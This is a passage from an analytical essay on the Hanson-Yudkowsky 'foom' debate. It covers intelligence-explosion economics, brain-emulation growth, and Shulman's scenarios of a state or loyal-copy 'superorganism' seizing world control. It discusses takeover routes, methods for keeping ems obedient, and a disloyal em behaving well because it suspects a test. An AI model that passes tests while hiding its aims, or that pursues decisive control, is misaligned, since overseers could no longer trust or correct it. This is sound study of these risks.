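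The two argued about it again in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to the chronology on LessWrong. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the question more carefully. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains from mental work on its own improvement, and he used a nuclear reactor to explain why small differences in that gain matter.

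In a reactor, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new splits that one split leads to is called *k*. If *k* is below one, the reaction dies out, and if it is above one, the reaction grows. In the first man-made self-sustaining reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was slow because a small share of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, knew this because he understood uranium atoms, but someone who had only watched the instruments as the reactor was built up would have had no warning.

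Yudkowsky used this comparison to label three views of AI, and said he didn't mean it as an argument by analogy. If *k* is well below one, AI fizzles. For example, an AI that does *w* units of work might get back only the logarithm of *w*. For 1,000 units that is about 6.91, and reinvesting that gain raises the result only to about 6.915. If *k* is slightly above one, the world economy gradually speeds up, with each AI contributing a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If *k* is well above one, the first AI to cross the threshold races ahead. It can rewrite its software immediately and buy or steal time on existing servers, so it needn't wait for new chip factories.

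Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosive case is human evolution. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to make, at least over that range. Humans then invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent of both, so its growth should be much steeper than ours. Yudkowsky calls the short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified" and offers the whole paper as an open problem. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would prove it wrong.

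Hanson reads human evolution differently. In the book, he says that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates and that the difference at first only let humans innovate faster. On this view, humans became so successful by sharing culture. Inventions may accumulate only when a species shares enough to pass a threshold, below which it loses them about as fast as it makes them. If so, a slightly better brain could have had enormous effects.

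This seems a good reason not to expect a slightly cleverer AI to be vastly more capable on its own. It is less reassuring about whether one AI could outcompete the others. Humans who could share culture all gained, and they left behind the primates who couldn't. An AI that crossed a similar threshold before its competitors might leave them behind too, unless they could copy what let it cross.

In 2008 Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. If changes to the designer matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. Hanson argued that the most dramatic events in the fossil record don't match this ranking well. The arrival of humans, farming and industry changed growth rates by similar amounts. He didn't believe that writing caused farming, since few people could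 write and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. He guessed that industry came mainly from a network of specialists, which a society could support only once its economy was large enough.

Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor and that he didn't know enough about the first humans to comment. His test casts some doubt on Yudkowsky's account of history, but no machine in that history could rewrite itself, so we can learn little from the test about one that can. Hanson was also less sure of his own method than he sometimes sounds. When Yudkowsky asked him about the possibility that the series of growth eras wouldn't continue, he put the chance of it ending at between a quarter and a half.

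### Why a speed-up might help everyone at once

Hanson's best argument is that even if Yudkowsky is right that better AI makes it much easier to build still better AI, we wouldn't know who benefits. *I Still Don't Get Foom* responds to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom plots one project's ability over time, and the line climbs steeply past the level of a single human and then past that of all humanity. Hanson noticed that humanity's level stays flat on the graph, which makes sense only if the project shares nothing and the rest of the world hardly improves in the meantime.

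In an invented example, a project starts with a thousandth of the world's research capacity and doubles its capacity every month. If everyone else stands still, the project catches up with the rest of the world after ten doublings, or ten months. But if the same kind of feedback works for everybody, the rest of the world might double every 30 days and the project, which is a little better at it, every 27. The project then needs more than seven years to catch up, and by that time the outside world has doubled about ninety times. The time to catch up depends on how much faster the project grows than its competitors, and Hanson asked Bostrom why that difference should be large when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can.

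A project might outgrow the world by keeping its improvements secret, but it would give up the income from selling them. A team that finds a better way to write software usually sells access to it and spends the money on its next project. Hiding the discovery stops others from building on it but brings in no revenue. A small team that keeps its discovery secret can still use whatever the rest of the world publishes or sells. Hanson's argument is strongest for small projects, which need the income most. A project with a rich owner could afford to keep its improvements secret for much longer.

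Hanson also asked his readers to imagine somebody in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and that it involved coal and iron. That person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square until everyone bowed. But industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. The comparison assumes that machine intelligence will be like industry in this respect, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom dispute. Hanson makes an exception for brain emulation, where he thinks a sudden gain could happen because an em that almost works isn't much use.

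J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI and thought Hanson was probably right about foom, described another kind of feedback in a comment on Muehlhauser's post. Almost nobody spent money on aviation before 1910. Once people saw that aeroplanes worked, money and talent poured in, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was running scheduled international passenger flights. Hall expected AI to speed up in the same way. This kind of acceleration spreads across a whole field, because investors who have seen one machine fly will pay other people to build more.

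Yudkowsky had two answers to the claim that everyone would speed up together. One, in a 2008 comment, was about the path that research takes. On a smooth path, he said, nobody wins everything, even if the projects share nothing. On a steeper path, a project could pull away through compound growth, but sharing would keep the others close. A path might also contain a cliff, where two projects could share all their results up to Monday and one could make a discovery on Tuesday that let it take over. He thought that molecular nanotechnology was probably on a steep path and that AI had a cliff. He didn't think the result had to be bad, since a winner could be benevolent.

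Hanson answered that people can turn any technology into a winner-take-all race by expecting others to treat it as one. He said Yudkowsky needed "a damn good additional argument" to show that AI would be far more of a race than earlier technologies. Neither had much evidence on this point, and neither could show whether the cliff existed.

Yudkowsky's other answer was that AI projects wouldn't be able to trade knowledge. If two AIs with different designs each learn what an apple is, they store the idea in different internal languages, so neither can use the other's version. He observed that people who wrote AI programs hardly ever imported knowledge from other programs. A project would therefore have to develop most of its abilities alone, and its rivals would gain little from its progress.

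Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then settle on common standards, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He argued that an AI would need a lot of content, and that its makers would have to find a way to give it much of what humanity already knows.

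Recent language models don't fit either position neatly. In a 2022 post, Hanson described them as fairly simple designs and basic algorithms applied to huge amounts of data, which is close to what he had called a fantasy. But much of that data is text that people wrote, so the models inherit human knowledge, as he said they would have to. Most of the leading models are also variations on one published design, the transformer. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to differ too much to learn from each other, and Hanson was closer to right on this point.

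### How lumpy innovation is

Hanson calls progress lumpy when it comes in a few large steps, one of which a single team might own. If progress instead comes in small steps from many teams, nobody gets far ahead. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* in 2019, he said that most innovation is many little things, with a few bigger ones once in a while. He names nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions.

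Yudkowsky thought he had found another exception in AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that taught itself to play the board game Go. It used none of what people had learned about the game over the centuries and played better as a result. He added that its ability had grown very quickly without any self-improvement, and asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending".

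Hanson took up that challenge on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that one very large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also proposed a test based on citations. More important papers tend to get more citations, so a field with lumpier progress should have more uneven citation counts. A paper in *Science* had found that the counts are almost equally uneven in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. For example, if papers average twenty citations in one field and four in another, about the same share of papers gets double the average in both. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning research would look much like other research, and he invited others to check.

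This was a fair offer because it gave his critics something to measure, but it was a prediction, not a result. Hanson himself noticed that researchers might give the most citations to the biggest advance in their field, however big it is. Every field would then have the same citation pattern even if the real advances differed greatly in size. He thought this unlikely. Another problem is that nobody can cite a discovery its owner has kept secret, and the scenario in dispute involves a secret discovery.

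A reader made the further point that research can progress gradually while its result arrives all at once. None of the many small improvements that went into the first atomic bomb produced an explosion on its own, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons. This would matter if AI had a similar threshold, such as the point at which a system can do all of its own research. The gradual progress beforehand would still help other teams to follow, as several countries did with the bomb, but perhaps not quickly enough.

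A commenter on the 2014 post suggested that an AI might not need thousands of better modules if it were good at finding ideas like the shipping container. Inventing the container required no new ships or ports. Someone thought of making a box the unit of transport, and world trade was reorganised around it. The suggestion is a real objection to Hanson's picture of intelligence, but the example supports his picture of the economy, because everyone who moved goods soon used containers.

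Hanson's *How lumpy AI services?* responds to the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that powerful AI could consist of many narrow services, such as translating, planning and testing, often from separate firms. Improving AI would be another service, and no single system would need to improve itself. Hanson agreed with the general idea and compared it with the economics of firms. Companies tend to make something themselves if it needs close coordination with their main business or if a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise they tend to buy it, which is why one huge firm doesn't do everything.

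Critics thought general systems would win. The AI researcher Rohin Shah said the lesson of deep learning was that a system trained on a whole task from beginning to end does better than one people assemble from parts. Another critic doubted that many complex tasks split neatly into pieces. Hanson answered that even the best systems of the day had a lot of internal structure and that larger ones would need more.

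The critics look closer to being right on this point. Hanson himself noted in 2022 that single models were doing impressively well across a wide range of tasks. But several firms can each own a general model, just as several firms can each build cars. Whether one project could outgrow the world depends less on the size of a single system than on how far the best system is ahead of the next.

### What language models change

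In *Foom Update*, a May 2022 post that Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson observed that the very best language models were not much better than the second and third best. He took this as weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly better than all the others. He called it weak because he thought truly general AI was still a long way off, and early systems may not resemble late ones.

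He also saw no sign of the mechanism that Yudkowsky had described. The systems of 2022 had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and their goals were simple and separate from the rest of the program. He conceded that architecture substantially affected the new models' performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. In 2014 he had written that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference.

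Hanson went further in *AI Risk, Again* (March 2023), from the same collection, listing what a foom would require. A single small venture would have to find one extremely powerful innovation and keep everyone else from using it throughout the explosion. The resulting system would have to grow enormous while avoiding the disorder common in large organisations. It would have to be an agent with its own plans, and its owners' tests would have to miss any change in its goals or come too late. Hanson found this possible but far from anything in our experience. Past ventures and innovations have been small compared with the world economy, and even in the three largest transitions, he wrote, large parts of the existing world grew together.

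He also expected the transition to take roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems. He based that estimate on past growth eras, so it isn't separate evidence against someone who thinks the pattern is about to end.

A few days later he added a note on language models. He granted that, with enough data and hardware, a system trained to predict the next word might match people at many kinds of work, including work that involves taking actions. But he said this wouldn't be enough for a foom. The system would also need to be very good at designing and testing other AI architectures, and even that wouldn't guarantee one.

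Some of this evidence is now out of date. Companies have built agents on top of language models and use them in their own AI research, so Hanson's 2022 point about the absence of self-improvement no longer holds. That brings Yudkowsky's mechanism closer to reality, but it leaves Hanson's question about competitors open. If a laboratory sells its best model, its rivals can use it in their research too. If it keeps a much better model for itself, only its own researchers get the speed-up, and the laboratory begins to look like UberTool. How long it could stay ahead would depend on how soon other laboratories caught up and how much the private model sped up the work.

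## How much power a head start in emulation would give

Brain emulation gives Hanson's critics a better case than self-improving software does. He accepts that ems might arrive suddenly, and he expects the economy to double every month or so once they exist. At that rate, a three-month lead would be worth as much as a 45-year lead today.

### Why output might double every month

Factories today can make machines quickly but can't make workers, so each new machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less output than the one before. In a simple textbook economy where capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines alone raises output by about 26%, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. In his chapter on growth, Hanson says the em economy would grow faster mainly because factories could make labour as fast as they make other capital. He doesn't think the ems' fast thinking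 matters much. Most of the growth would be in the number of ems and in the hardware, power and cooling they need. When Bill Woolsey asked on Econlib what all these ems would produce, Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what it needs to subsist.

Hanson estimates the economy's doubling time in two ways. The first is based on how long factories would take to reproduce themselves. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about a week. If it took ten times as long, the printer would need about five weeks. An economy also has to spend some of its output on things other than expansion. If an economy could reproduce itself in five weeks when all its output went to expansion, but only half did, it would double about every seven weeks.

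Hanson's other method is to extrapolate from past eras, in which the doubling time fell from about 250,000 years to 1,000 and then to 15. So growth sped up roughly 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry. If today's growth sped up by the same factors, output would double every three or twelve weeks, respectively. Hanson's own range, in a passage Caplan quoted, is one week to one month, somewhat faster than these rounded figures give. He uses one month for the rest of the book.

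Hanson's tentative explanation for the pattern is that societies have always grown by the fastest available way of spreading new ideas, and that each faster way became practical only when the economy was large enough. Farmers stayed in one place, so they could build up equipment and trade over long distances, and industry spread ideas through networks of specialists. The transitions to farming and to industry each took less time than the old economy took to double, and Hanson guesses that the next one might take about five years.

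Three eras give only two speed-ups to extrapolate from, and one is nearly four times the other. The method also uses no information about ems, so it would give the same answer for any technology that somebody expected to start a new era. A critic of Hanson's views on AI, in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, doubts that extending trends this way can tell us much in general. Looking at how long similar projects took helps planners because we know they usually underestimate, but we don't know which way forecasts about economic eras tend to be wrong. The estimate from factories seems better because it at least depends on something engineers can measure.

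### Caplan's bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan called fast growth the book's "single craziest claim". He wrote on Econlib that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow an em economy down, and that zoning alone could be enough. He argued that even the friendliest governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten whoever is in power. Natural resources and good locations would also run short, and if ems were bad at any crucial task, humans would have to do it at human speed. Caplan gave the claim a prior probability near zero and thought Hanson had made only a couple of flimsy arguments for it. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

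Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that people could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both eras, but people eventually overcame them, and his book is mainly about what happens once the obstacles to emulation are gone. He asked whether Caplan really thought nobody would remove them, even when doing so might "quickly allow a city or nation to dominate the world". In a later post he added that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models can predict much faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. Growth rates had already jumped more than fifty-fold twice.

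The precedents are a good answer to Caplan's near-zero prior, but they don't show that the economy would come to double every month. The 3D printer is also a weak model for an economy that needs advanced chips, since a modern chip factory takes years to build. Who would hold power depends more on the timing of growth than on its eventual rate, because bottlenecks would be worst in the first year or two, when a lead would matter most. In defending fast growth, Hanson also mentions that one city or nation could dominate the world, which he elsewhere thinks unlikely.

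### What a lead is worth

If output doubles every 15 years, an economy three months ahead of another on the same growth path is about 1% larger. If output doubles every month, a three-month lead makes it eight times as large, a six-month lead 64 times, and a one-year lead about 4,000 times. A country five years behind the leader today has an economy about four-fifths as large. With monthly doubling, a country only ten days behind would be four-fifths as large.

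A group that develops ems first might start with as little as 0.1% of world output. Its output would then have to double ten times to match that of a world that wasn't growing. The table shows what happens if the rest of the world doesn't grow for a while and then starts growing as fast as the leader. From then on, the leader's share stays the same.

| Months before the rest catch on | Leader starts with 0.1% and doubles monthly | Leader starts with 0.1% and doubles every two months | Leader starts with 10% and doubles monthly |
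|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.3% | 47% |
| 6 | 6% | 0.8% | 88% |
| 9 | 34% | 2% | 98% |
| 12 | 80% | 6% | 99.8% |

The leader's initial share of world output matters as much as the length of its lead. A company with 0.1% of world output that stays ahead for six months is very rich but doesn't rule anything. A country with a tenth of world output might have about half of it after three months.

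These figures make growing alone look easier than it would be. To double its output every month, the leader would need more of everything that goes into ems and factories, including chips, steel, power and land. A company buys most of these from suppliers, who would profit as it grew, and it could grow only as fast as they did. If it tried to make everything itself, it would first have to build a whole industrial economy. A large country with its own chip and power industries would already be much closer to having one, though it couldn't switch all its output to making ems at once.

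Rivals might also copy faster in a fast economy. An engineer running a thousand times faster than a human experiences 27 years in ten days, so a rival with fast ems could learn a lot in that time. A rival without ems would have to rely on human engineers, so access to ems matters a great deal.

### Which technology is ready last

Emulation needs computers, scans and cell models. Which of these is ready last would affect how many groups could make the first ems and how much warning everyone else would get.

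If computers are the last technology to be ready, people should see ems coming, because scans and cell models would already work and ems would only be too expensive to run. If an em costs a thousand times as much as a human worker and the cost of computing halves every two years, the em would become competitive after about twenty years, which gives many groups time to prepare. But the warning could also start a race. The economist James Miller described a similar case in a guest post for the 2008 debate collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky. A group with $300 million rents spare computing power for about a thousand hours and runs an em ten times slower than a person. Everyone then expects computers to get cheaper, and governments spend trillions trying to be the first with cheap ems.

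If scanning is the last technology to be ready, only a few groups might have good enough scanners at first. Computers would already be cheap, so the first good scan could lead to a great many copies at once. This probably wouldn't be a complete surprise, because scans of animal brains would show how far the technology had come.

The outcome is least predictable if cell models are the last technology to be ready. Computers would be plentiful, scans might already be in storage, and a team could get a failed emulation working by correcting a few mistakes in its models. Other teams might have no warning. The team would have a large lead for as long as it kept the corrections secret, but if they leaked, everyone with computers and scans could follow at once. Hanson guessed in 2008 that cell models might take longest. If they do, the first ems would probably arrive in this way, which is the hardest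 to prepare for.

### Hanson's race with many runners

In *Emulations Go Foom*, a November 2008 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson described how he thought the race to emulation would go. He called it the AI scenario he understood best. A trillion-dollar attempt with a 1% chance of success might be worthwhile for society, but investors won't pay for it. When the cost falls below a billion dollars, dozens of groups try. Most fail within a decade, since few investors will tolerate losses for longer, and the others learn from their mistakes. Eventually, one group makes an em that is clearly sane and cooperative.

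Hanson couldn't see how the leading group would be much more than a year ahead. He didn't think there were many different ways to emulate a brain, and news of a success would attract enormous investment to its rivals. The leader would use its head start to make its ems cheaper. He expected it to cut costs by several orders of magnitude fairly easily, after which further savings would be hard to find. It would start selling ems when they cost much less than the wages of some profession. Regulators, customers and workplaces might then take months or years to adjust.

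Different groups might be the first to emulate a brain, to sell ems, and to make them very cheaply. The winner of this race could make trillions, and a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But Hanson found it hard to see how anyone could get far enough ahead to take over without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

A year was a modest lead by the standards of 2008, but if output doubles every month, a year is twelve doublings, and the table shows how much that can be worth. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on the leader being unable to grow at the new rate for most of that year. His long list of delays gives some reason to expect this, but regulators and customers only delay a company that wants to sell ems, not one that keeps them for itself.

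### Shulman's million engineers

Carl Shulman, another guest contributor, described a leading project that does that in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. When an em engineer costs less to run than a human engineer costs to hire, the project no longer needs to look for experts, because it can copy the ones it has and run them fast enough to learn whatever they don't know. The amount of hardware it has then limits how fast it can improve its ems.

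In Shulman's simple formula, a project does research at a speed of *h* × *e*, where *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The value of *e* rises with *s*, the research done so far, measured in researcher-years. If *h* is ten times larger, every step takes a tenth of the time, however *e* depends on *s*. So a project that suddenly gets a great deal of hardware could make years of progress in days.

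Suppose that doubling the number of ems per computer takes 10,000 researcher-years. A thousand human engineers would need ten years, and a million ems would need about four days. Suppose also that each further doubling takes ten times as much research as the one before, while the number of ems only doubles. The second doubling takes 18 days, the third takes three months, and the fourth takes 15 months. Progress slows sharply, but in under four months the project is running eight times as many ems on the same hardware.

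The example assumes that a million engineers get a thousand times as much done as a thousand engineers. They probably wouldn't, because many would duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for earlier results. If a hundred times as many engineers sped up the work only tenfold, the first step would take about four months. Shulman's argument therefore depends on both the number of workers and how well research can be divided among them.

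### Whether the leader would sell

Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". Using its own product costs a firm whatever someone else would have paid for it. Suppose an em engineer costs $1 an hour to run and customers would pay $100. A leader that uses the em for its own research gives up $100, which is what its rival might pay a human engineer for the same hour. The leader is richer than the rival, but it doesn't get its research any cheaper. Yudkowsky thought the leader was buying its ems at wholesale prices. Hanson answered that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, firms would join together in huge cooperatives, but conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

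Hanson is right about the first few thousand ems. But if the leader tried to rent out millions, the price would fall towards $1, so it would give up very little income by using the millionth em for research. Hanson also expected customers to take months or years to accept ems, and during that time the leader would lose few rentals by keeping its ems for itself. His argument is stronger if computers are the last technology to arrive, because the leader would then have little hardware and could probably rent out every em at a high price. Shulman's argument is stronger if the cell models come last, because hardware would then be cheap.

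Miller suggested that a rival with a good chance of future profits could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman replied that this only works if lenders can expect to get their money back, and that they couldn't enforce a debt against a borrower who had become more powerful than the courts. The rival would also spend its money on human engineers, who can't be copied.

The leader could also earn income while keeping its secrets. Shulman suggested that it could use its ems to write books, games and music and sell them online through an existing company, without saying who had made them. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software firms sell services and keep their code private. Selling ems would close the gap mainly if the leader let its rivals hire ems who could design other ems. A firm that cared only about quick profits might do this, but one that had thought about the value of its lead probably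 wouldn't.

### Leaks and rivals

Hanson thought that information about progress would leak fast enough to keep leads small. Shulman agreed that secrets get out eventually, but said that firms and armies often keep them for months or longer. He wrote that the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported Communism, and that it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. Hanson replied that he had never said people can't keep secrets, only that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans did to chimpanzees.

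That comparison doesn't help much when a few months could be enough. But a lead in ems would be unusually vulnerable to theft. A rival that steals an engine design still needs people who understand it, while a rival that steals an em engineer gets both the design and the expert and can copy them. Stealing a single file could end the lead overnight if the em were willing to work for the thief and the thief had the hardware to run it. The leader would therefore want to keep its ems on a few computers it controlled completely, which would make them hard to sell and easy for a government to find.

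### When a government takes over

Shulman doubted that the project would stay private for long. He thought any American or Chinese president who understood that it was about to put most people out of work and upset the military balance would nationalise it. In his view, letting firms develop ems freely would be stranger than letting private citizens own nuclear missiles. The government could also give the project a large part of the country's server farms straight away.

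He described a state that scans only loyal and highly skilled people, tests their copies exhaustively, and puts them in charge of military robots, surveillance and research. Other countries could attack it only by risking nuclear war, as is the case today. After a short period of very fast research and building, the state extends its control to the rest of the planet.

Hanson said this sounded like a "crazy paranoid" rant and compared Shulman to Dr Strangelove. He argued that ems are a cheaper way to produce things, and that firms and countries would adopt them for profit, as they adopt other cheaper technologies. He added that war has become rarer, and that people who expect a total war tend to bring one about. Shulman answered that he didn't think peace was impossible. He wanted treaties backed by inspections because the alternative was to trust whoever was in the lead.

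A state could take over the leading project even if nobody wanted a war. Hanson assumed a race between private groups competing for customers. He excluded a strong world government and a powerful cartel, but not a national government that takes over the project within its borders. Such a government would start with a much larger share of world output, need no revenue from sales, and have more power to punish people who leak. Each of these would make a lead more valuable or help it last longer. Shulman's scenario seems more plausible than Hanson allowed if one state acted several months before the others could, but if several states had projects at about the same stage, none would have the lead it needed.

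### Evicting the Alices

A day after his first post, Shulman published *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, about how the owners of an em economy would keep control of it. Suppose millions of copies of a programmer named Alice live in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language replaces the one they know, and copies of Bob, who has learned it, will do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so they expect Google to shut them down. They are numerous and skilled, and many other ems expect to be shut down too. Shulman thought these ems would fight and take the owners' property unless somebody had a reliable way to make them obey. But he thought an ambitious project could use the same methods to build an obedient workforce and take over the world.

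In *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, Hanson replied that people in many poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old without living under a totalitarian government. He suggested that, to avoid revolts, owners could fit hardware with trackers that disable it, introduce new versions gradually, physically separate copies that will become obsolete together, and test ems in simulated revolts before hiring them. Copies of the same em could own the hardware and evict the others. Owners might also have to promise ems a cheap retirement at slow speed.

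Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and said that was his point. He asked Hanson how likely it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead could use them to set up a singleton. Hanson didn't give a number. He said that repossessing hardware, as lenders now repossess cars, and checking whether job candidates had a peaceful record were nowhere near enough to create a totalitarian world. Shulman said he had a detailed model of how it could happen, but that it would take several posts to explain.

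Hanson's methods mostly keep ems from acting together, which is useful to an owner who only needs them to leave quietly. A project trying to take over the world would need its ems to act together and stay loyal. The simulated revolts might help it choose reliable people, but keeping its ems divided wouldn't help. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would also live through 500 years in six months, and Shulman expected the project to keep restoring them from saved copies so that their values wouldn't drift.

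## Whether copies of one person would act as one agent

Shulman's loyal project depends on copies of one person continuing to want the same things. Much of everyday life in *The Age of Em* does too, since ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families. A clan that could act as a single agent would be a far more dangerous rival than workers who merely share a past. Shulman described in 2010 how such a group might form, and Hanson answered him a year later.

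### What a clan shares

In the book, Hanson makes the clan the unit of finance, legal liability, politics, wage bargaining and even shopping. If a copy of John wants to train as an engineer, the other Johns can lend him the money, and they know better than any bank how hard he will work. If he later cheats a customer, the clan pays the damages and every other John finds it harder to get work. This gives the clan good reason to watch its members and outsiders good reason to trust them. Clans also buy stakes in the firms that employ them. Hanson thinks this builds enough trust for ems to live at their employer's site, learn work habits that are useful only there, and stop trying to game the firm's evaluations.

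To stay united, a clan avoids situations in which its members would argue or compete. Members seldom meet directly, which Hanson thinks helps them bond. The clan can still coach a member through a voice in the member's head, using statistics on how similar copies have fared.

But an em is also loyal to its team, whose members come from different clans. In the big labour markets, teammates start together, socialise mostly with each other, and end or retire together. Hanson expects a new team to develop its own culture quickly, which makes the clan's advice less useful. He also thinks that because ems feel secure in their clans, they put more effort into identifying with their jobs and teammates. His clans stay numerous and limited because of these loyalties and because differences between jobs leave room for about a thousand clans. He mentions clans breaking up as a possible variation.

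Hanson expects loyalty within a clan, the set of ems copied from one person, to make nepotism a worse problem than it is in today's families. He thinks ems would need strong policies to suppress it. For example, an em might not trust an auditor named John to inspect a firm run by other copies of John. Identical twins are the closest thing we have to a clan, and Hanson expects clan members to trust each other more than twins do. That is plausible, but we can't learn from twins how much more.

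### Shulman's superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asks what would happen if some groups of copies went much further. He calls a group of related ems a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Biologists use the same word for colonies of social insects.

To build a group of copies that acts as one agent, somebody has to find an em with reliable loyalties. Copies start out with the same motives, so whatever tests reveal about a thousand of them should apply to the next million. Shulman suggested psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation software while it runs. Similarly, Hanson's ems agree to enter simulations they can't tell from reality, and ems in unusual situations behave loyally because they suspect a test. But a disloyal em would suspect a test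 too, so good behaviour is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. Observing the software would help only if people could interpret what they saw, and Hanson assumes ems will be mostly opaque.

A loyal em may also change, since copies with different experiences could come to want different things (value drift). To reduce this drift, members of a superorganism would agree to end after a limited time and be replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle, since Hanson thinks ems could afford to save a copy of themselves every five minutes of their own time.

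Members who accept deletion can also be more productive. People get tired, bored and distracted, and they sleep. A group could save an em at its best, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For example, an em that sleeps a third of the time and averages 60% of its best performance while awake would do two and a half times as much if it were always at its best. For a longer job, the group could let one copy learn what the job requires, save that copy, and start others from it.

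Shulman considered better training even more important. A group could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, test them, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could do the same with changes to the emulation software, most of which would leave the em impaired or mentally ill. Suppose training results follow a bell curve, with about two thirds of the copies within 10% of the average. The best of a thousand copies would be about 32% above average, and the best of a million about 49%. Some top copies would only have been lucky, so the next generation wouldn't inherit the whole gain. Shulman added that some improvements may work only on the person they were tested on. The more often that happens, the harder it is for other clans to catch up.

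### Who would agree to this

Shulman didn't think most people would have to be willing to end so that a copy could carry on. He cited the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, not identity. In a 2009 survey, philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. Shulman pointed out that the question covered only a person's successor. An em might feel differently about ending in favour of a copy made the night before, and the philosophers had nothing at stake when they answered.

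He offered other motives as well. A soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even an em that cares only about its own successors has a reason to make them loyal to one another. An em that makes two copies and cares about them equally will get more of what it wants if each copy cares about the other as much as about itself.

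With wages near subsistence, ems could barely pay for their hardware, so a group that got slightly more done could bid up the price of hardware until the others couldn't afford to exist. Shulman concluded that superorganisms could easily dominate an unregulated market and become most of the em population. Members of a superorganism also wouldn't want to escape and undercut their own clan, so it could recover its training costs without patents or courts.

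A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thought a ban would put it at a disadvantage. If economies double every few weeks, a rival that allowed superorganisms might soon be strong enough to impose its own rules.

### War and treaties between superorganisms

Shulman also argued that superorganisms would be harder to deter. He imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction, either of which could destroy the other completely in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Inhabitants who care about themselves would each face a 90% chance of death, which gives them a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, the same loss would be no worse than the everyday deletion and replacement of its members, because it could build new hardware from the spoils and run its saved copies again. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in a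 little over three months.

The example has only two powers. With three equal powers, an attacker that loses nine tenths of its strength is left facing a neighbour ten times as strong, which also doubles every month. Unless it captures most of its victim's economy intact, it stays behind, however little its members mind dying. The example also assumes that selfish ems would die permanently. Hanson points out that ems needn't fear death in a war, though they would fear the destruction. If they keep backups somewhere safe, a selfish em and a member of a superorganism would both mainly be risking property. Shulman's point still holds for ems without safe backups, and for a superorganism with only one serious rival.

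Loyal copies could also help keep the peace. Suppose two countries, each governed by copies of a different em, want to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other. In Shulman's scheme, the countries set up inspection teams that include copies from both sides and run inside a program whose code anyone can read. Any member can raise the alarm on its own. The teams send only short, public messages, which leaves little room for secret codes, and they regularly return to a saved state, so nothing they learn can help either side plan an attack. If more and more superorganisms joined, the result could be a global singleton.

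A country could have a trusted copy watching each of its other residents. Shulman noted that these copies could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

The treaty matters more for Hanson's forecast than the war, because it could work without any clan outgrowing the others. A world of a thousand equal-sized clans could still be a singleton if they all trusted the same inspectors.

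### Hanson's reply

In a 2011 LessWrong post that shared the abstract of Shulman's paper, a reader was "mystified" that Hanson kept writing about ems without mentioning Shulman's work. That October, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) divided the paper into a general argument that evolution favours groups with shared values and a specific one about ems.

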